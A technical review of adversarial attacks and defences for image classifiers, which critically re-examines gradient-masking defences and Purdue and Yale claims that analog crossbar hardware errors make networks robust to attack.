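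*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five ways of cleaning an image before classification. JPEG compression and reducing the image to 3 bits, which leaves eight brightness levels, involve no randomness. The three random methods are cropping, which averages the network's predictions over 30 random crops; total variance minimization, which drops a random half of the pixels and constructs the simplest image that fits the rest; and quilting, which rebuilds the image from similar patches of clean photographs. The attacker knew the network but not the transformation. After retraining on transformed images, networks using the random methods classified up to half of the attacked images correctly, while JPEG compression and reduced bit depth gave little protection. Guo and colleagues concluded that randomness was particularly important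 for a strong defence.

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) puts the randomness inside the network, as an analog chip does. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) switched off a random subset of neurons in every layer on each run. SAP draws neurons with probability proportional to their activation and keeps those drawn at least once. If a layer has activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, the weakest neuron has a 10% chance per draw, so after four draws it survives with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%. SAP then divides each surviving activation by its probability of survival, so the weakest neuron outputs either 2.9 or 0 and its average stays at 1. This noise changes on every run and depends on the signal, somewhat like read noise. SAP reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.8% to about 83%.

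Another defence adds Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer during both training and inference, which resembles hardware noise even more closely. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes it and SAP as representative random defences of the time.

### Averaging gradients over the randomness

Expectation over transformation attacks the average behaviour of a random network. If f_r is the network with random setting r, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients:

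∇ₓ E[ L(f_r(x), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f_r(x), y) ] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓ L(f_{r_i}(x), y)

At each step, the attacker draws k new random settings, runs the current image through the network once with each, and computes a gradient for each run. The attacker then averages the k gradients and takes one PGD step along the signs of the average.

This attack keeps drawing new versions, whereas the hardest test of Xie and colleagues used the same 21 throughout. Athalye and colleagues found that the earlier attack had overfitted to those 21. Xie and colleagues had considered it computationally impossible to attack all 12,528 versions together, but an attacker can sample from them instead. With averaged gradients, accuracy dropped from 32.8% to 0.0%, and the new attack changed each pixel by at most 8/256, less than the single step of 10/255. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network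 misclassified the image in all ten of ten runs, so the result did not depend on a few unlucky draws.

### A smooth substitute in the backward pass

Averaging doesn't help if the individual gradients are useless. Reducing an image to 3 bits turns the brightness scale into a step function, and *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) notes that automatic differentiation cannot backpropagate through such a function. The slope is zero on every step and undefined at the edges, so PGD has no usable gradient for changing the pixels.

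Yet the rounding hardly protects the network. The eight levels are 1/7 apart, or about 36/255, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can push it to the next level only if it is close to a rounding boundary. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 22% of pixels are close enough to the boundary in the direction the attacker wants. But each of those pixels then jumps by 36/255, so the average change after rounding is 0.22 × 36/255, or 8/255, the same as without rounding. In a linear model, the attack would be as strong as before, on average.

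Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gives the attacker a usable gradient in such cases. The attacker first runs the image through the real network, including the rounding, and records the activations. The attacker then computes derivatives from the loss back to the image, using the true derivative for ordinary layers and the derivative of a smooth substitute for the layer that lacks a useful one. For rounding, the substitute can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1, so the gradient for the rounded pixel passes unchanged to the original pixel. The attacker uses the resulting gradient to update the original image, then repeats the process. Because the gradient is approximate, the attack may need more steps.

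When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes, instead of keeping the real forward pass, their attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

They got past JPEG compression and reduced bit depth with the identity function, and past random cropping with averaged gradients. Total variance minimization and quilting are both random and hard to differentiate, so they combined the two techniques. The strongest of these defences had kept over 60% accuracy, and the combined attack brought it to 0% at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. (Athalye and colleagues give no separate figure for reduced bit depth.)

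Thermometer encoding, another defence based on discrete levels, replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers reported 50% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, which BPDA reduced to 0%. They reached 80% by combining it with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. BPDA lowered that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The combined network had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

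An analog chip poses the same problem as these defences. The hardware-in-the-loop attack of Roy and colleagues is a form of BPDA that uses exact multiplication as the smooth substitute.

### The two attacks on stochastic activation pruning

Athalye and colleagues faulted the SAP paper for testing only single gradient steps, although it also includes an iterative attack with averaged gradients. Their own attack averaged ten gradients per step, and they reported 0% accuracy at a budget of 8/256.

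That result was wrong. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, traced the error to Carlini's re-implementation of the defence. Dhillon and colleagues had averaged the network's output over many runs, but Carlini used a single run and, to keep clean accuracy near 83%, doubled the number of draws per layer, which made the pruning much milder. When the pair restored the original setting and averaged over 100 runs, the attack pushed fewer than half of the images into its target class, even after more than 10,000 steps.

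Dhillon and Carlini also tried adversarial images computed on the ordinary network, without SAP's pruning, and 70% of them fooled the pruned network. This attack ignored the defence but did better than the one that took it into account, which suggested that the pruned network's gradients were misleading. They therefore ran the forward pass with pruning and the backward pass without it, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

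The scaling of the surviving neurons may explain why this works. When a neuron that rarely survives does survive, the defence multiplies its value by a large factor, so individual gradients vary widely and averaging ten of them doesn't remove the noise. The pruning leaves each activation's average unchanged, so the gradient of the unpruned network is a rough but noise-free estimate of the average gradient. For a noisy chip, a gradient computed from the exact digital weights could serve the same purpose.

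Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA often makes an attack less effective unless the attacker applies it carefully, so a failed BPDA attack on a chip is weak evidence that the chip is robust.

The table gives the accuracy remaining after the adapted attacks. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/256, except in the attack on the input transformation, where the limit applies to the total size of the change.

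| Defence | Images | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Forward pass with pruning, backward pass without | 0.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Averaged gradients | 0.0% |
| Strongest input transformation | ImageNet | Averaged gradients and BPDA | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Ordinary iterative attack | 47% |

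### Warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect gradient masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps, which suggests that the longer attack gets stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows everything the other does.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. It could always have replaced the image with one from another class.
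- Random search within the budget, with 100,000 or more samples, finds adversarial examples that the gradients missed.
- A larger budget does not bring more successes.

The first sign was already in the results of Xie and colleagues, where accuracy was 32.8% under the single-step attack and 62.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. It wasn't conclusive, because the single-step attack also changed the image more.

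Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add several checks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Doubling the number of attack steps should make no difference, and transfer attacks from a similar undefended network should do worse than white-box attacks. For random defences, they advise freezing the randomness at one value and attacking again. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is faulty. A tester can't freeze the read noise of a physical chip but can freeze it in a simulation.

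The second warning sign is less useful for analog hardware because, as they observed, the best gradient-free attacks in 2019 did poorly against randomized networks. A noisy chip may therefore withstand both PGD and Square Attack only because its noise disrupts them.

Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects to checklists in general. It treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and looks for a metric that could reveal it, much as validation accuracy reveals overfitting. This view suits analog chips because the gap between the attacker's gradients and the chip's grows with the hardware error.

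### What the defenders replied

The theoretical case for randomness comes from game theory. Dhillon and colleagues describe attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which each side's best strategy is generally random. Suppose a defender has two networks, and an attacker can change any given image to fool either network, but no single change fools both. A defender who always uses the same network gets every attacked image wrong, while one who picks a network at random each time gets half of them right, even if the attacker knows both networks and the odds.

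The argument holds only if the networks have different weak points. Random versions of one network may share most of theirs, and the 70% success rate of images computed without pruning suggests that SAP's versions did. Dhillon and colleagues saw a related effect with dropout, which switches off neurons with equal probability. Networks trained with dropout gained little robustness from it, and the researchers suspected that training had made all the random versions behave alike. Hardware-aware training is designed to have this effect. If their suspicion is correct, the better a network tolerates its chip's errors, the less those errors will protect it from attack.

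In another reply, *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test of a random defence has to use its average output, F(x) = E[f(T(x))], where T is the random transformation. F is not random, but attack studies typically averaged only 10 to 30 runs, and an image that fools such a small sample may not fool F. This standard is fair for a defence that averages many runs, as SAP does. For a chip that classifies each image once, the relevant figure is the share of single runs that are correct.

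The choice of success criterion can change the result greatly. If the chip misclassifies an altered image in 60% of runs, the attack succeeds 60% of the time when judged on a single run. With only two classes, it almost always succeeds when judged by a majority vote over many runs. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, it succeeds only 0.6% of the time.

Some defenders withheld information instead. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) responds to the problem of obfuscated gradients by hiding the first processing step in obfuscated logic, which nobody can query without a key. Carlini and colleagues accept secrets in a defence if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them through queries. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected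 output from the observed one.

By that standard, fresh hardware noise is a legitimate secret, provided that the attacker knows its distribution. Fixed errors are a poor secret because an attacker who has the exact weights can begin to estimate them by comparing the chip's outputs with the correct ones. Rewriting the chip would replace only some of these errors.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports the same difficulty in malware detection. Attackers can often work out the pre-processing, because there are few common choices, and then craft attacks that transfer. The paper proposes scrambling the input with a secret key and a cipher based on AES, a standard encryption method. A chip's errors are poorly suited to serve as a secret key, because manufacturers have good reason to make them small and easy to measure.

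### Later tests of defences

By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included adaptive attacks, but these were still not enough to test the defences properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Most added no robustness. The designers of twelve defences accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

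The attacks needed no new tools. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest activations in a layer, so a tiny change to the input makes the output jump. Its designers intended this to make gradients useless. Where a loss is hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying attacks that use only the network's scores or its final answer. They conclude that a claim of robustness must be tested with a strong attack designed for that defence, not that the ideas behind the thirteen defences are worthless. For analog hardware, applying averaged gradients or BPDA with standard settings is therefore not a sufficient test.

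Research on random defences now often deals with attackers who can only submit queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) distinguishes defences that randomly alter the input from those that alter only the scores an attacker sees. Altering the input can change the network's answer and so lower clean accuracy, while altering only the scores the attacker sees leaves the answer unchanged. Hardware noise affects the scores before the chip picks a class, so it can lower clean accuracy just as a randomly altered input can.

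### Five checks for a claim about hardware

The failures of the software defences suggest five checks for any claim that an analog chip resists attacks:

1. Compare the chip with a digital network that has the same clean accuracy and the same training, including any training with noise.

2. Average the gradients over repeated runs, and keep doubling the number of runs until adversarial accuracy stops falling. Ten runs were too few for SAP, so a tester should also try a backward pass without noise.

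3. Let the attack continue past the decision boundary until it has used the whole budget, then check the final image on new runs.

4. Give the attacker a fitted model of the chip. The attacker can record the chip's outputs for many inputs, fit a differentiable model to them and use it for the backward pass, while the chip itself does the forward pass. If this attack succeeds much more often than one based on the exact digital weights, the chip had mostly benefited from the attacker's ignorance.

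5. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. With a budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. If accuracy levels off well above that, the attack isn't working properly, and the results at 8/255 are unreliable too.

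## Purdue's simulated crossbars, with and without an informed attacker

Kaushik Roy's group at Purdue University claimed early on that hardware errors can hinder attacks, and tested that claim against an attacker who has a model of the chip. The first version of the work, *Robustness Hidden in Plain Sight* (Roy, Ibrayev and colleagues, 2020), used PGD attacks computed either on the network itself or on other networks. The later version, *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, presented at the Design Automation Conference in 2021, added Square Attack. Both versions used the same classifiers and the same three simulated crossbars.

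### How a simulated crossbar goes wrong

Much of the error in these crossbars comes from unwanted resistance in the wires and in the circuits at either end. A simplified column shows the effect. Suppose that all the current of column j has to pass through an extra resistance r on its way out. This raises the voltage at the foot of the column by r × I_j, so every device gets that much less voltage than it should, and the column delivers

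I_j = Σ_i V_i G_ij / (1 + r Σ_i G_ij)

instead of Σ_i V_i G_ij. A column with a higher total conductance loses a larger share of its current. In the two-column example from the start of this report, the correct currents were 5.0 and 4.8 µA and the total conductances were 40 and 28 µS. With r = 5 kilohms, the currents drop to 4.17 and 4.21 µA. The answer changes from class 1 to class 2, although every device has exactly the right conductance.

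A formula this short can't describe a real crossbar, because the resistance is spread along the rows and columns and each device's conductance also changes with the voltage. GENIEx, a modelling tool that Roy's group had developed earlier, instead uses a small neural network trained on circuit simulations of many combinations of voltages and conductances to predict the distorted currents. Roy and colleagues made three such models of resistive-memory crossbars. They put them into a simulator based on PUMA, a published design for an accelerator with thousands of crossbars, and ran ordinary image classifiers on it without retraining them.

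The non-ideality factor (NF) of a crossbar is the share of the output current that goes missing:

NF = (expected output − actual output) / expected output

In the two-column example, the factor is 0.17 for the first column and 0.12 for the second. Larger crossbars have a higher factor because more devices send current through the same unwanted resistance. Devices with a higher ON resistance, which is the lowest resistance they can be set to, draw less current and so lower the factor.

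| Crossbar size | ON resistance | Non-ideality factor |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 300 kilohms | 0.07 |
| 32 × 32 | 100 kilohms | 0.14 |
| 64 × 64 | 100 kilohms | 0.26 |

The simplified formula comes fairly close to these values. With every device at its ON resistance and r = 550 ohms, chosen to match the last row, it gives 0.11, 0.15 and 0.26.

If all columns share the 26% loss, it mostly just rescales the scores. Differences between columns do more to change the answer, and a single factor for the whole crossbar doesn't capture them.

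GENIEx always returns the same currents for the same voltages and conductances, so the simulated chips have no noise that changes from run to run. Two chips of the same design also behave identically. The study therefore tests only one kind of fixed error, which depends on the input. An attacker has no random noise to average out, but does have to learn how the error changes from image to image.

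### Attacks computed on exact weights

The uninformed attacker assumes the network runs on exact digital hardware. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-20 classifier on CIFAR-10. It labels the three crossbars by their non-ideality factors, and the last column is a software control with no analog hardware.

| Attack | Digital | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 4-bit input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
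| None | 92.44 | 90.35 | 90.42 | 88.34 | 89.84 |
| White-box PGD, 1/255 | 19.64 | 17.56 | 46.12 | 54.98 | 55.29 |
| White-box PGD, 2/255 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 8.51 | 17.22 | 14.94 |
| PGD on substitute networks, 4/255 | 18.91 | 17.15 | 26.60 | 30.35 | 31.89 |
| Square Attack, 4/255 | 9.29 | 36.47 | 73.79 | 71.18 | 75.85 |

(The published table prints the change in clean accuracy on the 0.14 crossbar as +2.02 points. The accuracies beside it show that this is a drop of 2.02 points.)

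The 0.26 crossbar loses 4.10 points of clean accuracy and gains 35.34 points under PGD at 1/255, which changes each pixel by at most one brightness level. At two levels, the gain is less than half as large, and the crossbar misclassifies more than four in five attacked images. The 0.07 crossbar does slightly worse than the digital network under both PGD attacks, so a small hardware error lowers accuracy somewhat without protecting against PGD.

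Square Attack produces by far the largest gain, but this is weak evidence of robustness. The attacker ran the search on the digital network and used the resulting images against the crossbars. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) designed the search to stop at the first adversarial example, so many of these images were probably only just past the decision boundary and returned to the correct class on the crossbars. This explanation is plausible because the 0.07 crossbar offers no protection against PGD, yet its accuracy under Square Attack is almost four times that of the digital network.

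On harder tasks, the gains are smaller and clean accuracy falls further. On CIFAR-100, the 0.26 crossbar raises accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 5.78% to 28.47%, but clean accuracy falls from 71.42% to 55.48%. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, adversarial accuracy rises from 0.40% to 10.30% and clean accuracy falls from 69.56% to 62.50%. At 2/255, the crossbar classifies five of the thousand attacked photographs correctly, and the digital network classifies one. The first version of the paper reported a gain of 31.70 points on ImageNet, but that figure counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

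The crossbars helped less against attacks computed on a different network. When the attacker used a smaller ResNet trained on the same data, at 6/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 12.94% for the digital network and 21.54% for the 0.26 crossbar. On ImageNet, where the attacker used the much older AlexNet, the crossbars brought no improvement. Roy and colleagues suggest that hardware errors matter less the more generic the attack is. This would be expected if the gains come from gradient mismatch. An attack that works across architectures cannot depend on fine details of one network's loss, so small changes to those details barely weaken it.

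### The same gain from rounding the image

The last column of the table gives the accuracy of an ordinary digital network that receives images rounded to 4 bits, a defence that Guo and colleagues had tested. The attacker does not know about the rounding. The results under attack are all within five points of those of the 0.26 crossbar, and at 1/255 the two are almost equal, at 55.29% and 54.98%. They are also close on CIFAR-100, at 30.45% and 28.47%, and on ImageNet, at 9.6% and 10.3%. Rounding preserves more clean accuracy than the crossbar, by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and almost nine on CIFAR-100.

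Four bits allow 16 brightness levels, which are 17/255 apart. Rounding therefore moves a pixel by up to 8/255, several times as far as the attack does. The attack loses much of its effect because the network receives a different image from the one on which the attacker computed the gradient. An attacker who knows about the rounding can correct for this, as Athalye and colleagues had already shown.

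So any unknown disturbance of about the right size may produce gains like these. Stochastic activation pruning did even better in the same comparison, with accuracies of 64.26% at an attack budget of 1/255 and 44.85% at 2/255. But in a 2020 erratum, Dhillon (the defence's lead author) and Carlini reduced its accuracy to almost nothing at a larger budget.

Roy and colleagues concede that the crossbars fall short of some software defences, but point out that the hardware provides its robustness without extra computation and that a designer can still add a software defence. The crossbars save little computation compared with rounding, since dropping the last four bits of each pixel takes almost none.

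### When the attacker has the right crossbar

The informed white-box attacker uses the hardware-in-the-loop attack described earlier, running the forward pass on a simulated crossbar and computing derivatives with exact multiplication. The next table shows the accuracy of the 0.26 crossbar when the attacker's simulation matches it exactly. The last column is the share of the original gain that the informed attacker removes.

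| Images and budget | Digital | Crossbar, uninformed attacker | Crossbar, informed attacker | Gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, 1/255 | 5.78% | 28.47% | 9.73% | 83% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.40% | 10.30% | 0.80% | 96% |

Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from the attacker's ignorance of the hardware. *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, also describes the earlier gain as significantly diminished once the attacker has access to the crossbar.

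Roy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the errors help even against an attacker with full knowledge of the hardware. The best evidence is CIFAR-10 at 1/255, where the crossbar still leads by 9.20 points. But the attack did not quite use full knowledge, because its derivatives ignored the hardware errors. In the simplified column, the true derivative of the current with respect to V_i is G_ij / (1 + r Σ_i G_ij). The attacker uses G_ij instead, and so gives too much weight to columns with a high total conductance.

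In the two-column example, exact multiplication gives a change in class 1's lead of −10 µA per volt on the first row and +22 µA per volt on the second. The true values on the distorted crossbar are −9.2 and +18.0. The calculated signs match the true ones, so PGD would still take the correct step. Signs can be wrong when the effects of the columns nearly cancel, and these errors can build up over the many layers of a deep network.

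A better-equipped attacker could avoid this problem. Roy and colleagues argue that no simple differentiable function describes the errors, but GENIEx is itself a neural network, so software can differentiate it. The simulator's rounding steps would still need a smooth substitute. Until someone tries this attack, it is unclear whether the 9.20-point gain comes from a robust network or a weak attack. I would guess that the weak attack accounts for most of it, because so little of the gain remains at 2/255.

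Even if those points are real, they have to make up for the accuracy the crossbar loses on clean images. Suppose a share q of all images are attacked at 1/255. On CIFAR-10, the crossbar loses 4.10 points on clean images and gains 35.34 on attacked ones, so it gets more images right overall only if q exceeds 4.10/(4.10 + 35.34), or about 10%. The informed attacker raises this threshold to 31% on CIFAR-10, from 41% to 80% on CIFAR-100, and from 42% to 95% on ImageNet. Few applications face attacks on most of their inputs, although an owner might accept the trade if a successful attack did much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

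### When the attacker has the wrong crossbar

An attacker might have a crossbar of a different design from the target. Roy and colleagues computed white-box attacks on the 0.26 crossbar and used them against the other two. On the 0.07 crossbar, they left 43.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1/255. The uninformed attack had left only 17.56%, so this attacker would have done much better without any crossbar model. (The text of the paper gives 0.60% for the uninformed attack. That is the ImageNet entry for the same crossbar, and the CIFAR-10 entry in the table is 17.56%.)

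The opposite happened on the 0.14 crossbar, where accuracy was 46.12% under the uninformed attack and 31.78% under the attack computed on the wrong crossbar. CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern. Compared with the uninformed attack, the attack computed on the wrong crossbar left accuracy higher on the 0.07 crossbar (28.21% versus 6.53%) but lower on the 0.14 crossbar (10.86% versus 24.22%).

The non-ideality factors suggest an explanation. A digital network multiplies exactly, so its factor is zero. That puts it 0.07 away from the 0.07 crossbar, while the 0.26 crossbar is 0.19 away. For the 0.14 crossbar, the digital network is 0.14 away and the 0.26 crossbar is slightly closer, at 0.12. Modelling the wrong crossbar seems to hurt the attacker only when that crossbar is less like the target than a digital network is.

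An attacker who can test images on the target can compute an attack from each model and keep whichever image works. Accuracy on the 0.07 crossbar is then at most 17.56%, below the digital network's 19.64%, and on the 0.14 crossbar it is at most 31.78%.

### Attackers who only submit queries

The uninformed case is rather artificial for a black-box attacker, because it assumes that the attacker queries a digital copy of the network and then attacks the analog version. Someone attacking a product would normally query the product itself, so the recorded scores would contain the hardware errors whether or not the attacker knew that the chip was analog.

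Roy and colleagues attacked the 0.26 crossbar on CIFAR-10 using PGD at 4/255. Its accuracy fell to 30.35% when the substitute networks were trained on digital outputs, and to 1.27% when they were trained on the crossbar's own outputs. The digital network kept 18.91% against substitutes trained on its own outputs, so at first sight the crossbar looks easier to fool.

But the same attack images left the 0.07 crossbar with only 1.95% accuracy, even though it behaves almost like the digital network under every PGD attack in the first table. The images would probably have reduced the digital network to a few percent too, although the table lists no such test. If so, the substitutes trained on the crossbar's outputs produced stronger attacks, and the 18.91% reflects a weaker attack on the digital network. Perhaps the distorted scores led to smoother substitutes, which tend to transfer better, but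 the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

On CIFAR-100, it mattered more whether the substitutes matched the target. The images reduced accuracy on the 0.26 crossbar to 2.17%, compared with 12.59% for images from substitutes trained on digital outputs. On the 0.07 crossbar, they reduced accuracy to 8.54%, about the same as the 8.03% with the digitally trained substitutes.

The informed version of Square Attack queried the 0.14 crossbar directly. At 8/255, it reduced the crossbar's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 66.60%, compared with 67.50% when the attacker queried and attacked the digital network, so the large gain seen in the uninformed test disappeared. The same images also worked against the 0.26 crossbar, where accuracy was 64.10%. Most of the 2.5-point difference between the crossbars could come from the 0.26 crossbar's lower clean accuracy.

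However, this is a weak test because the attacker had only 30 queries per image. With 1,000 queries and half the perturbation budget, Square Attack had reduced the digital network's accuracy to 9.29%. Andriushchenko and colleagues allow 10,000 queries in their main experiments. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of about 13/255, their successful attacks took an average of 73 queries for one standard network and 197 for another. The medians were 11 and 24, so a short search finds the easy images but misses those that take hundreds of queries.

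The 66.60% is therefore not an estimate of how well the simulated crossbar would withstand a patient attacker. There is little reason to expect the crossbar to do better than the digital network, because it has no fresh noise to disturb the attacker's search.

### From simulation to hardware

GENIEx approximates a circuit simulation, which is itself an approximation of a chip. Stavrakakis, Smeele and colleagues (2026) say in *X-Sim* that current simulators of such crossbars still sacrifice either accuracy or speed. Slow simulation may be why the informed Square Attack had so few queries and used only 1,000 images.

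The results also depend on a kind of error that many designs keep small. Rasch and colleagues stress that the voltage lost in the wires varies greatly with crossbar size, wire resistance and device conductance. Their simulated networks lost little accuracy even when the estimate of this error was multiplied by more than ten, though the original estimate was about five times too low. A designer who wants accurate answers will aim for a low non-ideality factor, but the crossbar with a factor of 0.07 gave no protection against PGD. Fresh noise might protect a chip in some other way, but the Purdue simulations can't test that. Lammie and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers still did not understand well how much each source of noise contributes.

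Roy and colleagues expect differences between real chips to make attacks harder to transfer. In their simulations, the matching attacker had an exact copy of the target, which nobody could buy. But small differences may not protect a chip much against attacks built with substitute networks. On CIFAR-10, attacks using substitutes trained on the 0.26 crossbar reduced accuracy on the 0.14 crossbar to 1.45%, and two chips of the same design should be far more alike than those two crossbars.

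## Yale's simulated crossbars and the measure called adversarial loss

Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020), in *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, made a stronger claim than the Purdue group. They reported that crossbar errors improve a network's robustness by more than 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the attacker computes the attack on the crossbar itself. But they measured robustness by how much accuracy the network loses under attack, and a network that has already lost accuracy to hardware errors has less accuracy left to lose. Most of the improvement disappears after accounting for this.

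The pair, from Yale University, trained two image classifiers of the standard VGG type, VGG8 on CIFAR-10 images and the larger VGG16 on CIFAR-100 images. They mapped both onto simulated crossbars of 16 × 16, 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 devices. Device resistances ranged from 20 to 200 kilohms, with a random variation of 10%. The simulation also included resistance in the wires and 1 kilohm in the circuits at each end. These crossbars distort currents heavily. By the simplified column formula used for the Purdue crossbars, 1 kilohm at the foot of a column would remove 44% of the current from 16 devices at their lowest resistance and 76% from 64, compared with 26% in the worst Purdue crossbar.

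All the simulated resistances are linear, so together they effectively replace the stored conductance matrix with a different one. The network on the crossbar is therefore an ordinary network with altered weights. Bhattacharjee and Panda left the nonlinear behaviour of transistors for later work.

Like the Purdue group, the Yale researchers tested both an uninformed attacker, who crafts adversarial inputs using the software network, and an informed one, who uses the crossbar version. They later named the two attacks SH (software inputs on hardware) and HH (hardware inputs on hardware).

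### The argument from altered gradients

Bhattacharjee and Panda explain the protection as gradient obfuscation. They treat the network's loss as roughly equal to a crossbar's output current, and write the distorted current as the ideal current minus a deviation γ. An attacker who works on the exact network changes the image by

Δ_ideal = ε · sign( ∇ₓ I_ideal )

while an attacker who works on the crossbar changes it by

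Δ_non-ideal = ε · sign( ∇ₓ (I_ideal − γ) )

They argue that because the two changes can differ, hardware errors push the attacked image in another direction, and many images stay on the correct side of the decision boundary.

The equations show that the gradient's direction can change, but not that the new direction is worse for the attacker. The crossbar computes I_ideal − γ, so the gradient of that expression is the correct one for attacking it. Suppose the exact loss is 3x₁ − x₂ and the deviation is x₁ − 2x₂, so the crossbar's loss is 2x₁ + x₂. An attacker who follows the exact gradient raises x₁ by ε and lowers x₂ by ε, which increases the crossbar's loss by 2ε − ε = ε. If the attacker instead follows the new direction, which is the crossbar's own gradient, both inputs rise by ε and the crossbar's loss increases by 3ε.

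Many deviations don't change the direction. If γ is the same for every image, its gradient is zero. If γ is a fixed share of the ideal current, the signs stay the same, as with uniform drift. The argument is therefore a reason why uninformed attacks might fail, but not informed ones.

### Clean accuracy hidden in the loss

Adversarial loss is clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Panda interpret a lower loss as greater robustness. But the loss cannot exceed clean accuracy, so a crossbar that classifies 78% of clean images correctly has a loss of at most 78 percentage points, even if every attack succeeds.

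With VGG8 on CIFAR-10, PGD at a budget of 2/255 causes a loss of 83.66 points in software and 74.79 points on the 16 × 16 crossbar when the attacker is uninformed. The crossbar's loss is 8.87 points smaller, which looks like a gain in robustness. At 32/255, the losses are 86.88 and 78.41. If PGD leaves no correct answers at this much larger budget, these losses equal the clean accuracies, and subtracting the losses at 2/255 from them gives the adversarial accuracies at 2/255.

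The table shows this for two networks. The second was trained with random noise added to its activations, as a crude way to prepare it for hardware errors. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Network and attack | Loss at 2/255 | Loss at 32/255 | Estimated clean accuracy | Estimated adversarial accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in software | 83.66 | 86.88 | 86.88 | 3.22 |
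| Ordinary, crossbar, uninformed attacker | 74.79 | 78.41 | 78.41 | 3.62 |
| Ordinary, crossbar, informed attacker | 71.78 | 73.92 | 78.41 | 6.63 |
| Noise-trained, in software | 81.25 | 84.16 | 84.16 | 2.91 |
| Noise-trained, crossbar, uninformed attacker | 72.57 | 75.38 | 75.38 | 2.81 |
| Noise-trained, crossbar, informed attacker | 68.90 | 70.46 | 75.38 | 6.48 |

Against the uninformed attacker, the gain shrinks from 8.87 points to 0.40 for the ordinary network, and from 8.68 points to slightly below zero for the noise-trained one. The attack success rate, which also accounts for clean accuracy, is about 96% for the ordinary network in software and 95% on the crossbar.

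The estimates are minimums, because some images may still be classified correctly even at 32/255. In *QUANOS* (Panda, 2020), an earlier paper on quantization, the PGD attack took seven steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel at most 14/255 from its starting point. If the crossbar study used the same settings, its attack could not use all of the largest budget. Images that were still classified correctly would raise all the estimates, but they would affect the comparison only if there were more of them on the crossbar than in software. An attack this large probably leaves few in either case, since the digital network in the Purdue study had only 0.51% accuracy at 2/255.

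One relation holds without any assumption. The gain in adversarial accuracy equals the fall in adversarial loss minus the clean accuracy that the crossbar gives up. The full 8.87 points could be real only if the crossbar gave up none, and the paper's own bar chart of clean accuracies shows a drop, which grows with the size of the crossbar. (The chart can't confirm the estimated drop of 8.47 points exactly, because it leaves out the random device variation.)

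In one comparison, Bhattacharjee and Panda warn readers not to mistake a lower adversarial loss for robustness. The noise-trained network has a lower loss than the ordinary one on the 16 × 16 crossbar, but this comes from its lower clean accuracy. The same warning applies to their comparison of crossbars with software.

### Why the informed attack did worse

The network kept about three percentage points more accuracy under the informed attack than under the uninformed one. This difference doesn't depend on the estimates, since both attacks targeted the same network, with the same clean accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Panda had expected it, reasoning that hardware errors interfere with generating the attack.

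That is hard to reconcile with their simulation. If the crossbar amounts to a network with altered weights, software can compute its gradient as easily as the original's, and a direct attack should do at least as well as one computed on another network. When it doesn't, a tester should suspect gradient masking or a faulty attack. PGD may have stopped in a local optimum or needed more steps. If the simulator drew new device variations after the informed attacker had computed the images, those images were also designed for a slightly different chip.

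Either way, an attacker who has the crossbar can still use the images computed in software, so 3.62% is a better estimate of the ordinary network's accuracy under attack on the crossbar than 6.63%.

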